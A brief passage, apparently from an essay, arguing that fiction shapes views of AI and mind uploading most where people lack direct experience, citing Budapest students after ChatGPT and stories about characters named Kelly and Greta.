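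Fiction probably influences people most when they have little else to go on. After ChatGPT appeared, the students in Budapest relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI. Nobody has met an upload, so people who think about uploading have to rely on what others tell them, and for many that means stories about characters like Kelly and Greta.
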